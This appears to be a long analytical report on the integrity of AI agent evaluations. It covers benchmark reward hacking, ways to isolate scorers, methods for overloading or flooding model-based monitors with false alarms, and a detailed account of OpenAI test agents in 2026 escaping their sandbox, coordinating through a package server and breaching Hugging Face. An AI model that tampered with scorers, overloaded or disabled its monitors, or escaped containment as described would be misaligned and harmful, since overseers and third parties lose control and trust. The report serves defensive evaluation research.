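The 50 per cent figure is harder to interpret, and it would be unwise to treat it as a general rate. It was the same for both language models, but each ran with two agent designs, so it could come from one design that tampered in every episode and another that never did. Both models, TinyLlama and a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, are also far weaker than those CAISI and UK AISI tested.

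In the control runs, full protection added about 2 per cent to the median running time. With the ordinary agents, a trusted scorer added 25 to 31 per cent, or about an hour to a four-hour test, because these agents triggered more evaluations and each one required extra checks. Blocking access to the test data added only a few per cent.

### Why the scorer is within reach

*RewardHackingAgents* deliberately put the scorer in the agent's folder, but many real benchmarks have a similar weakness. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) calls it an "isolation failure" when a benchmark's agent and evaluator share an environment or even a process. Its automated auditor, BenchJack, reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving their tasks, according to *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026).

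Letting the scorer share the agent's environment is convenient because the scorer usually has to run the program to find out whether it works, and the agent's machine already has the right files and software. But running the program also lets the agent's code act again after the agent has stopped, and that code could alter the tests or print a false result.

Moving the scorer out of the agent's sandbox does not always prevent the agent from interfering with its tests. Inspect runs its scorers outside the sandbox, but a scorer that needs to run the agent's code typically runs it inside the sandbox where the agent worked. The standard SWE-bench harness uses a fresh container, but reads the verdict from a test log that the agent's code can write to.

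In CVE-Bench, the agent and the scorer share the target server. The evaluator can't lock the server, because attacking it is the task. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that security tests are unusually hard to protect because cheating on them takes the same skill they measure. If the target is a well-checked encryption library and the test runs in a container on an ordinary Linux system, escaping the container may be easier than finding a flaw in the library. They conclude that the test environment has to be more secure than the target.

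### Separating the agent, the test run and the verdict

Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, a framework that keeps the agent, the test run and the verdict separate. In one task, the agent must extend a small programming language so that it can take every second letter of a string, turning "abcdef" into "ace".

When the agent has finished, SplitBench stops its environment and copies the files the agent changed into a fresh environment with no network access. A small program there runs the modified language on "abcdef" and reports the output. A trusted component called the Oracle, which runs outside both environments, compares the output with the expected answer, "ace". Even if the agent's code takes over the second environment completely, it can't find the expected answer there. A false report that all tests passed has no effect, because the Oracle checks the output itself.

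Crashes and timeouts in the second environment count as failures, since the agent's code controls everything in it. If the container software itself fails, the attempt is invalid and never counts as a pass.

Language models converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and another coding benchmark to this format, at a median cost of about 10 dollars per task. SplitBench and the original scorers agreed on 98.7 per cent of attempts. The conversions came with 429 attacks tailored to the tasks, of which the original scorers accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result was guaranteed, because a conversion was admitted only if it rejected its attacks.

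In a harder test, agents could read the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75 per cent of their completed attempts. Houlamy and colleagues attribute most of the rest to weak tests in the original tasks and none to a flaw in SplitBench.

Separating the scorer from the agent's code does not fully protect it from denial of service, because the scorer still has to read what that code returns. In one conversion, the Oracle used a number supplied by the agent's code to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the host's memory. SplitBench now runs the Oracle under time and memory limits and fails any case whose output crashes it.

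*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined six standard isolation mechanisms. Running the scorer in a separate environment removed most of the ways agents could see hidden answers or tamper with the score. None of the six helped when a pipeline treated a crash as a pass, or when the success criterion was too weak. They would not have prevented the CVE-Bench crashes from counting as successes, because even a perfectly isolated scorer would still have passed GPT-4o if it was set to check for an unresponsive server.

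Isolation is also limited by what the task allows the agent to reach. In OpenAI's July 2026 tests on the ExploitGym benchmark, agents got around network controls through a package server they had permission to use.

### Reading logs or building better benchmarks

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that a score alone cannot support three conclusions people draw from it: that the agent has the capability, that the capability will carry over to real use, and that the agent is safe to deploy. Testing any of these conclusions requires a record of how the agent reached its result.

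Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which an agent has to work out which records in a telecom company's files belong to the same customer. In one run, the agent wrote a program to match the records. In another, it found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and submitted them in the required format. Both runs passed, so a reviewer can tell which was honest only by checking the log of the agent's actions.

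Log analysis can also show that a score is too low. Reviewers of τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer service agents, found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Without those 25, the share of tasks that models solved consistently over five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent, averaged across 13 models.

Evaluators can fix faulty tasks and close known loopholes by designing better benchmarks. Half the tasks in τ-Bench Airline were faulty, and fixing them would correct the score for everyone who uses the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified restores its tests before grading, so edits to them had no effect. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two stricter checks that cut agents' success rates on the affected tasks by up to 10 and 32.5 per cent.

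The first of those fixes also shows why design alone is not enough. An agent based on GPT-4o kept succeeding at a task that should have been difficult for it. When Zhu and colleagues investigated, they found that the agent was contacting a forbidden server directly instead of making the target application do so. They could close the loophole because they had examined how the agent succeeded. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* argues that as tasks get longer, even careful designers will fail to anticipate every shortcut.

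Another reason to read logs in a safety test is that scores don't show failed attempts to cheat. Once a designer has closed a loophole, an agent that tries to exploit it and fails gets the same score as one that made an honest mistake. That score is correct, but the attempt may be what the evaluator most needs to know about.

CVE-Bench measures whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw, and flooding a small test server until it crashes is poor evidence of that. Some object to marking such a crash as a failure, because only outcomes matter to them and a real attacker might be happy to crash the server. An evaluator who wants to measure denial-of-service attacks should build a test for them.

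The most practical objection to log analysis is that reading long logs is expensive and the models that read them make mistakes too. Supporters reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out a long task. This seems right for behaviour that is visible in the agent's actions, but it is less convincing where the reader has to rely on the agent's own account. In UK AISI's experiments, models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning.

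Logs, like scorers, can fail when they are not isolated from the agent. *RewardHackingAgents* recorded file access from inside the process it was monitoring, and could miss files opened by a separate program. Transcripts omit other information, such as which files the scorer received and where the final score came from. Zheng and colleagues' system collected this information from the test infrastructure and was 96 per cent accurate in identifying whether an agent had cheated, compared with 36 per cent for a detector that read only transcripts. Zheng and colleagues were evaluating their own system, but the large gap strongly supports using an independent channel for monitoring agents, such as operating-system telemetry.

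## Overloading the models that grade and monitor agents

Keeping the scorer and logs out of the agent's reach stops the agent from editing them. But a language model that grades or monitors the agent still has to read what the agent wrote and fetched, and that text affects both how long the model takes and what verdict it gives. An ordinary server goes down when it receives too many requests, as OpenAI's Artifactory package server did in July 2026. A model-based monitor can fall behind on a normal number of requests if each one takes much more work than usual. Even a monitor that keeps up is useless if it raises so many false alarms that it blocks legitimate runs or people stop reading its alerts.

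Many monitors have little spare capacity. *The Agent Knew* (2026), a study of ways to forecast and stop unauthorised actions by agents, timed a 27-billion-parameter monitor on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. One call took 33 seconds, while the agents' turns took between 5.8 and 30 seconds. An agent that acts every 5.8 seconds would outpace such a monitor even without an attack. Running 24 calls together reduced the processor time to 3.2 seconds per call, so each processor could handle about 19 calls a minute.

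### An hour with a slow monitor

Suppose a monitor can read 50 transcripts a minute and 40 arrive. It is busy 80 per cent of the time and keeps up. Then something makes every transcript three times as costly to read:

capacity = 50 / 3 ≈ 16.7 a minute

growth of the backlog = 40 − 16.7 ≈ 23.3 a minute

backlog after an hour = 23.3 × 60 ≈ 1,400 transcripts

wait for a new transcript = 1,400 / 16.7 ≈ 84 minutes

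The wait grows by 1.4 minutes for every minute the slowdown lasts, and delays continue after the cause is gone. If new transcripts return to normal after an hour, the 1,400 in the queue still need as much work as 4,200 normal ones. The monitor has spare capacity for only 10 normal transcripts a minute, so it needs seven hours to clear the queue.

A few very costly transcripts can have the same effect. If a share p of them takes k times the usual work, then:

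capacity = 50 / (1 + p(k − 1))

The monitor falls behind once p(k − 1) exceeds 0.25. The threshold for p is one transcript in eight when k is 3, one in 48 when k is 13, and about one in 250 when k is 63.

Agents can use up the spare capacity just by working longer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a cost formula for monitors. The reading cost grows in proportion to the length of the run if the monitor reads each message once, but with the square of the length if it rereads the whole run at every step. For a run of 100 equally long messages, the first kind of monitor reads 100 messages and the second reads 5,050. In the example, the second kind would fall behind if runs became 12 per cent longer, and its costs would triple if they became 73 per cent longer.

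An evaluator's settings also affect how much output it generates. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) studied models that check an agent's actions before the agent takes them. Turning on reasoning in one model raised its median output on one set of tasks from 94 to 554 tokens (the word fragments that models process).

### Skipping, sampling, queueing or pausing

In the example, 2,400 transcripts would normally arrive during the hour, but the slowed monitor can read only 1,000. How the evaluators handle the other 1,400 determines what they lose.

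| Rule | Transcripts read in the hour | Alarms | Speed of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip whatever the monitor cannot read in time | 1,000 of 2,400 | None for the other 1,400 | Unchanged |
| Read a random sample | 1,000 of 2,400 | Each bad run has a 42% chance of a reading | Unchanged |
| Queue everything | 1,000 of 2,400, the rest later | Up to 84 minutes late, and getting later | Unchanged |
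| Pause agents until the monitor catches up | All 1,000 that the agents produce | On time | 2.4 times as long |

Skipping slow transcripts and sampling at random give the same monitoring coverage, but sampling is much safer. If the monitor gives up on any transcript that takes too long, the unread transcripts are the ones that somebody made slow to process. With a random sample, the evaluators control which transcripts go unread. They have a 93 per cent chance of reading at least one of the relevant transcripts if an agent misbehaves in five runs, but they will probably miss the misbehaviour if it occurs in only one.

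Some benchmarks already skip items that the judge fails to grade. *SaaSBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, excludes an item from the score if the judging model is unavailable or its reply is unreadable. This rule let the agent with 65 lost runs pass. A judge may also decline to answer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), which evaluated a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, found that its judge, Claude, refused to score two of six safety items regardless of the tested model's answer. It recommends reporting the judge's refusals for each item. Reporting timeouts the same way would be just as useful.

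Queueing loses nothing and is fine for grading finished runs, because the results just arrive later. It is a poor choice for live monitoring of an agent that can reach the internet. In the Anthropic incidents, an alarm after 84 minutes would have come too late for the malicious package.

Pausing the agent is the only rule that keeps both full coverage and timely alarms. The pause has to include any programs the agent left running in the background and, like any fail-closed rule, it lets an attacker delay the test.

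### Making the monitor slow

Work on slowing reasoning models began with question answering. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, planted irrelevant but laborious problems in documents a model consults. The model worked on them in its hidden reasoning and still answered the user's question. OpenAI's o1 used 13 times as many reasoning tokens on one set of questions and 46 times as many on another, with no loss of accuracy on either. The increases for coding agents ranged from 1.1 to 12.7 times, and all the resulting programs passed their tests.

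Newer models were no more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

A monitor is harder to overload because it is instructed to assess the text, not to solve problems in it. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) tested OverThink and five other methods on a guardrail, a monitor that allows or blocks each action before the agent carries it out. None lengthened the guardrail's reasoning by more than 20%.

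Zhou and colleagues developed text that makes a guardrail prolong its safety analysis. They prepared it on one open model and tested it on that model and seven others, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. The text made reasoning 13 to 63 times as long as harmless text of the same length did. The attacker needed no access to the guardrail, only a way to put text where the agent would read it.

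They also tested four kinds of working agent system. The longest delay was in a multi-agent system, where one guardrail call took 731 seconds, 148 times the normal time. This was extreme, since attacks by the same route averaged 8 times the normal time. But if about one call in 590 took 148 times the usual work, the monitor in the queue example would be overloaded.

The damage also spread to agents that had not read the text. When four worker agents shared a guardrail and one of them forwarded the planted text, the group's throughput fell by 23.3 per cent. The other workers waited roughly two minutes for their turn.

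### Making the monitor cry wolf

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) studied models that screen requests to a chatbot. They added a short string of text to harmless requests and counted how many the safeguard blocked. With full access to the internals of Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safeguard model, they found strings of about 30 characters that made it block over 97 per cent of the requests.

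Without that access, the attack worked much less well on some models. It blocked at most 16 per cent of requests to GPT-4o, and strings developed on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7 per cent. The same strings blocked 66 per cent of requests to Llama Guard 2, a closely related model.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, found the same pattern with images, which matters for monitors that read an agent's screenshots. They made small changes to everyday photographs and paired them with realistic user requests. With full access to a guard model, they got it to reject 70 to 86 per cent of these harmless inputs, depending on the model and the size of the change. Images altered to fool one guard model fooled the others less than 4 per cent of the time.

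Both attacks block honest users if the safeguard acts automatically. In an evaluation, the alarms may instead go to human reviewers, which creates a second queue. At 2,400 transcripts an hour, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces 24 alarms an hour. If each takes ten minutes to check, the evaluators need four people to keep up, and one person can handle a rate of only 0.25 per cent. At 10 per cent they need 40 people, so an attacker can overwhelm them with a false-alarm rate far below 97 per cent.

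Computer security teams have struggled with alert fatigue for years. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys a decade of attempts to filter and rank alerts with AI. Making a monitor more sensitive can add to the alert load. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), which reports missed cases and false alarms separately, found that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed less misbehaviour but raised somewhat more false alarms.

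A pipeline's design can also keep alarms from having any effect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that judged customer transactions handled by an agent. Over 220 rounds of testing, the judge wrote 125 notes about possible problems, but no round failed. The release check responded only to hangs and hard-coded tests, so the notes could not affect it.

### Do capacity defences work?

Limiting input length helps a monitor that rereads the whole run, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the length. A limit would have done little against the text in Zhou and colleagues' tests, which caused far more reasoning than harmless text of the same length. It also leaves the end of a long run unread, and the misbehaviour may be there.

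Filters that look for suspicious text did no better. A common detector of planted instructions gave Zhou and colleagues' text a score below 0.001, where 1 means certain detection. Kumar and colleagues tried three safeguard products, and none flagged their text. When they had another model remove irrelevant passages, text written to fit the document no longer caused a slowdown, but the accuracy of the answers fell by roughly half. That loss would be worse for a monitor, since a passage that looks irrelevant may be the evidence it needs.

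Altering the input has similar problems. Blurring or compressing Shi and colleagues' images lowered the attack's success rate from 78 per cent to between 61 and 71 per cent. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences for text. Both reduced the attack's success, but in the worst cases the safeguard then caught less than 30 per cent of unsafe requests and blocked over 10 per cent of safe ones.

**Time budgets.** A time budget limits the damage from any one transcript, but brings back the choice between failing open and failing closed. Zhou and colleagues gave a web agent ten shopping tasks and its guardrail 30 seconds per action. When a timeout meant "allow", the agent submitted a payment after 10 of its 11 steps on that task had timed out. When a timeout meant "block", the guardrail stopped 34 of 55 actions. The agent completed six tasks when timeouts allowed actions and three when they blocked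 them, compared with five when there was no attack. The unchecked payment is a clear failure, but ten tasks are too few to draw firm conclusions from the completion totals.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins under either rule. This is too pessimistic for scoring after a run, when no action is waiting for approval and the pipeline can leave the transcript unscored until the monitor has capacity.

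The budget must also leave room for a verdict. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, models that always reason first used up a 10-token budget before giving an answer. Kumar and colleagues suggest using text the attacker cannot change to estimate the effort needed. For a monitor, that text could be the task description, but not the transcript.

Some models are less likely to produce overly long output. Zhou and colleagues tested one guardrail that had been trained to give brief verdicts, and planted text alone did not make it write at length. They slowed it 14-fold only by forcing it to continue past its normal stopping point, which an attacker who can only plant text could not do. They also warn that more capable models produce longer loops, but their evidence is mixed. The same web page slowed GPT-4o mini 27.6-fold and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 6.9-fold.

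*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) proposes using a model's attention patterns to detect excessive or repetitive reasoning and intervene while it happens. This is less crude than a fixed cutoff, but it requires access to the monitor's internals.

**Separate capacity.** With a budget of three times the normal work, the monitor in the queue example would need capacity for 120 normal transcripts a minute, 2.4 times what it has, to be sure of keeping up. Dividing the existing capacity between tests costs less and at least contains the damage.

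Suppose the 40 transcripts a minute come from ten tests, and those from one test start taking 30 times the usual work. A shared monitor's capacity drops to 12.8 a minute, and all ten tests fall behind. If each test has its own monitor that can read five a minute, the other nine don't fall behind, and the evaluators can see which test to investigate. But spare capacity in one test can't help another. None of these experiments tried separate monitors, so the evidence for them is this arithmetic and the delays Zhou and colleagues saw with a shared guardrail.

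*StepShield* (2026) uses fixed rules to check each step of an agent's run and calls a language model only when the rules give no confident verdict. The rules settled 74.2 per cent of steps. If they settled the same share of transcripts in the queue example, only about 10 a minute would reach the model, which could keep up even at a third of its usual speed. The model would still fall behind if each transcript took 13 times as much processing.

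StepShield estimates that the share of transcripts sent to the model rises only from 25.1 to 26.9 per cent as the share of misbehaving agents rises from 1 to 20 per cent. But an agent that learned what triggers the rules could get all of its transcripts sent to the model, or none. Evaluators should therefore have the model also read a random sample of the transcripts that the rules don't flag.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a screen that checks agent runs for signs such as failed tool calls, taking a median of 7 microseconds per run. Despite its speed, the screen did worse than random selection in one live trial. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, and an unmonitored agent got 100 of those tasks wrong. Choosing 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Part of the gap came from variation between runs, but the trial gives no reason to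 trust the screen to catch anything beyond execution errors.

*The Agent Knew* offers a more promising screen, which reads the agent's internal state in 9 to 19 microseconds. The screen generates no text, so nobody can slow it by making it reason for longer. For one agent model, it raised false alarms on 9 per cent of harmless actions, against 1.5 per cent for the language-model monitor, but the rates otherwise matched. Even 9 per cent would be acceptable in a first screen, since the next monitor can check the flagged actions. The main limitation is that outside evaluators often have no access to an agent's internal state.

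### From laboratory guardrails to evaluation pipelines

The slowdown results probably carry over to other models better than the false-alarm results. Zhou and colleagues' text worked on models they had not used to prepare it, while most of the high false-alarm rates depended on full access to the safeguard. Keeping the monitor's weights private therefore gives an evaluator some protection against false alarms, but much less against slowdowns. An evaluator who uses a well-known open model as the monitor loses that protection.

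Evaluators also need to measure the normal false-alarm rate on their own transcripts. Shi and colleagues reported rates of at most 0.4 per cent on unaltered images, but *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that they had already excluded images that the guard flagged and replaced requests that set it off. An evaluator cannot remove transcripts that set off its guard, so its normal false-alarm rate may be far higher.

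In all these attacks, researchers played the role of an outsider. None of the experiments tested whether an agent under evaluation would overload its own monitor, although the agent writes much of what the monitor reads. In a closed test, the evaluator controls most of the text the agent doesn't write, so an outsider has few places to insert an attack. Agents that browse the live internet are more exposed. Many of the models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer monitors may respond differently.

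Evaluators can check their own capacity without attack text. They can replay old transcripts at several times the normal rate, mix in the longest ones, and measure how late alarms arrive and how many transcripts go unread.

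## OpenAI's July 2026 outage, reset and unmonitored evaluations

On 4 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing overloaded one of the company's own servers. A week later, agents in the same evaluation broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its agents until 20 July. The case includes an overload, a crash, a reset and a missing monitor in a working pipeline, and OpenAI has published dates, and often times of day, for most of the steps. Unlike in the guardrail experiments, the overload was not aimed at a monitor, and nothing suggests that the agents meant to crash anything.

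The server ran Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. Agents in OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but many tasks require software packages, so Artifactory fetched packages from the internet and the agents downloaded them from there. In its first public account, in July, OpenAI called this environment highly isolated because the agents could use the network only to install packages. However, many of the sandboxes used the same store with the same login, and the store itself could reach the internet.

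### Messages in the package store

The main source for the early events is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on files in Google Drive that the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, but wrote a file to the store while trying. On 12 May, another agent with a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. The shared login allowed agents to write files, so they did not have to break in.

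By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them fetch internet pages through Artifactory, and they had learned part of the method from the board. An internal OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access at about this time. In *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone date the company's knowledge from this point.

OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The model had access to Artifactory and could read what earlier agents had left there. It appears to be the unreleased model that later did most of the damage.

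OpenAI's list of events is probably incomplete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents scoped out Hugging Face*, citing a Reuters report, says independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had used two hijacked Hugging Face accounts to send unusual files to Hugging Face's servers from 13 May. OpenAI had reported that an agent used an exposed login to look for a protein file on 13 May, and that others used exposed logins on 26 May to create a repository and a web proxy on Hugging Face. Digital Trends says the new findings go well beyond OpenAI's original account. Researchers who reviewed the activity thought it looked like reconnaissance, but found no evidence that it led to a break-in at the time.

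On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security tool reported that something inside the research network was probing other machines. Responders traced the probing to the evaluation and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. This diagnosis was essentially right and came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

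These agents were attacking the wrong machines, even if an alert about hacking is perhaps easy to explain away when the test asks agents to hack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

### ExploitGym and its unsolved tasks

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, the agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and must develop a working attack that uses the flaw. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a flag, as in the capture-the-flag exercise described earlier.

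Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of these tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the Hugging Face incident came from this group. If D is the number of tasks discussed, the chance that a task came up was 0.93D/198 for the unsolved ones and 0.07D/700 for the rest:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that some model had solved.

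Some of the unsolved tasks are very hard, and others are impossible because nobody can exploit the software through the flaw named in the task. The benchmark's developers did not intend to include impossible tasks, but it is often difficult to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did after testing resumed in July.

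The agents also had a lot of time, and OpenAI allowed some of them far more reasoning than its public products do because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board. An honest agent could not succeed at an impossible task, and since the models rarely gave up, it kept looking for other ways.

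Within hours of setting up the July board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so a calculated one would have passed. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw. They believed OpenAI's scorer included this check and spent days trying to get past it.

OpenAI first said that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Either way, the scores would not have revealed the problem, because an agent that submitted a calculated flag would have looked skilled, as GPT-4o did when it crashed the server in CVE-Bench.

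Evaluators can find their riskiest tasks, even without knowing which ones are impossible, by using old results to list the tasks that no model has ever solved. This takes minutes, and evaluators should add monitors and time limits to runs of these tasks first.

### The outage and the rebuild

From 26 June to 4 July, agents had administrator control of Artifactory. They ran commands on the server and exchanged the results through the board. The traffic made the server unavailable late on 4 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July.

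The server failed under heavy traffic, which is a common fault, and the responders began by trying to recover it. While doing so, they found an unauthorised administrator account, unapproved storage areas, and add-ons that could run commands. Within a day, they had stopped treating the outage as an ordinary fault and opened a security incident.

The second misreading lasted longer. The responders concluded that someone had exploited a flawed server, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' logins, stopped giving new workloads the shared login, blocked the known flaw and reported it to JFrog. These steps were sensible against an outside intruder, but the intruders were agents under test, and OpenAI was about to restart the tests.

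According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. But one team had seen messages in late May, and the responders of 27 June had identified the board and the evaluation behind it. The pipeline failed at its last step, because this information did not get from the people who read the alerts to the people who could stop the tests.

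The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July with an empty message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a side effect of the rebuild. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI deleted the messages, while OpenAI's technical report states that responders preserved the old server's storage. Probably both are true, and the messages disappeared from the live service but survived on the stored copy. Preserving the storage was the right decision. But anyone who investigated the live server after 6 July found a clean machine, and to learn about the board they would have had to open the old storage or ask a colleague who knew about it.

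The rebuild also did not change the agents' learned behaviour, because clearing a server does not alter what a model has learned. OpenAI had trained the persistent model while the message board and the internet route were available. In a later review, it found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during a training run that contributed to this model.

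At 12:56 UTC on 6 July, before testing resumed, the new server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses through it. The attempts were another sign that something, presumably an agent, was still looking for the old route. OpenAI now plans to raise alerts for failed attempts to get around network restrictions as well as successful ones.

### From the restart to the alarm

Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and it took the agents about a day to get back online.

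| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach an outside website through Artifactory |
| 8 July, 16:01 | An agent writes the first message on a new board |
| 9 July | Two agents take control of the machines that host their sandboxes; the network blocks one of them, which then gets out through Artifactory |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 Hugging Face logins that it found exposed on the internet |
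| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses internal credentials to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face production server |
| 12 July | Agents gain administrator access to several Hugging Face clusters |
| 13 July | Agents copy Hugging Face source code and steal a key that lets them forge administrator logins for Artifactory |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker |
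| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security tool flags unusual account activity connected with Artifactory |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in |

Wijk and colleagues report that roughly 1,200 agents used the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. The unreleased model led it, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in, and some copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

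This board did not bring the server down, and OpenAI's timeline contains no alert between the restart and 19 July. In early July, by contrast, the accidental denial of service had led responders to discover the agents' administrator access. If the agents had sent less traffic then, OpenAI might have discovered it much later.

The alert came on 19 July, about eleven and a half days after the first outside connection on 8 July and nearly eight days after the first command on a Hugging Face production server. These intervals overstate how well the monitoring worked, because the alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own network, and that activity had played no part in the break-in.

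OpenAI made the connection to the attack almost by chance. The agents had stored files in an outside account, and responders found Hugging Face logins in the files. When they asked Hugging Face to revoke the logins, they learned that it had already revoked two because of the attack.

On 9 July, an agent replaced Artifactory's stored copy of a test target with its own version. If the pipeline had then reloaded the target, the agent would have been attacking a machine it already controlled, which could have falsified the test result without any change to the transcript or the scorer. OpenAI found no evidence that any test loaded the replacement.

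The agents kept running after the alarm went off on 19 July. By 14:43, they had read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the sensors of the tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI's account does not indicate that they used these to switch the tool off, but it was the only working monitoring channel, and it had come within the agents' reach. At 17:34, an agent captured a flag by solving its task as intended. Responders began shutting down the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

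The responders then had to remove, among other things, 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and 311 storage areas they had used for messages. OpenAI blocked the evaluation altogether and later removed Artifactory from the environment.

### Safeguards that were not running

OpenAI protects its public products with several layers of safeguards, but the agents in these evaluations ran without most of them. After the incident, the company ran its own tests of what each layer would have done, and it describes some of the results as preliminary.

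| Safeguard | What it does | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Detect and block dangerous cybersecurity work | They would have flagged the agents' output in ExploitGym |
| Production system prompt and harness | Tell the model to stay within bounds | The tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold |
| Auto-review | A second model checks risky tool calls before they run | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
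| Chain-of-thought monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning and actions, and raises alerts | It would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach |

The classifiers had to be off for a test of hacking ability. It is less clear whether the production prompt should have been left out, because it would have made the agents better behaved but might also have hidden what they could do for a user who removed it.

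Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a model reads another model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, would not have affected the measurement. Huang complained that the companies turned off filters and monitoring together, but OpenAI's later account qualifies this. Before the incident, its monitors covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI says in a separate post that it had focused on internal deployments and major training runs because it considered them the highest-risk work.

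ExploitGym should have been near the top of that ranking, because it gave unusually persistent models a reason to attack software, removed their filters and let them work for a very long time. Cost may have influenced the choice, although OpenAI does not give it as a reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent.

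### Was this an ordinary isolation failure?

Many security engineers would explain the case without mentioning the agents' goals. Thousands of untrusted programs shared one server and one login, and the server could reach the internet. A competent human tester would have tried the same route on the first day. The remedies are old: separate logins, read-only access, and no path to the internet from any machine that a sandbox can reach.

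OpenAI accepts much of this. Its technical report calls least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "as vital as ever", and says that groups of agents do not change the rules of security intrusions. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company also concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Agents with the same access behaved differently, and some found the message board, recognised the activity as unethical and left.

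The events of 6 to 8 July pose a problem for a simple version of the isolation view. OpenAI had removed the shared login and blocked the known flaw, but within about two days agents had found another way out. Engineers can fairly reply that repairing one flaw did not isolate the agents, since the store still had its own connection to the internet. That reply seems right about containment, because a sandbox should not rely on every agent declining to leave when it fails if even one does leave.

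However, weak isolation does not explain why OpenAI failed to notice for so long. A team had seen the forbidden access in May, a month before the agents controlled the server. Better isolation would have prevented this escape, but it would not have helped anyone recognise the next one.

### Monitoring after the breach

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This rule would have covered the July evaluations. For OpenAI's newer Astra models, which may be able to do critical harm in cyberattacks, the requirement applies whenever they use tools.

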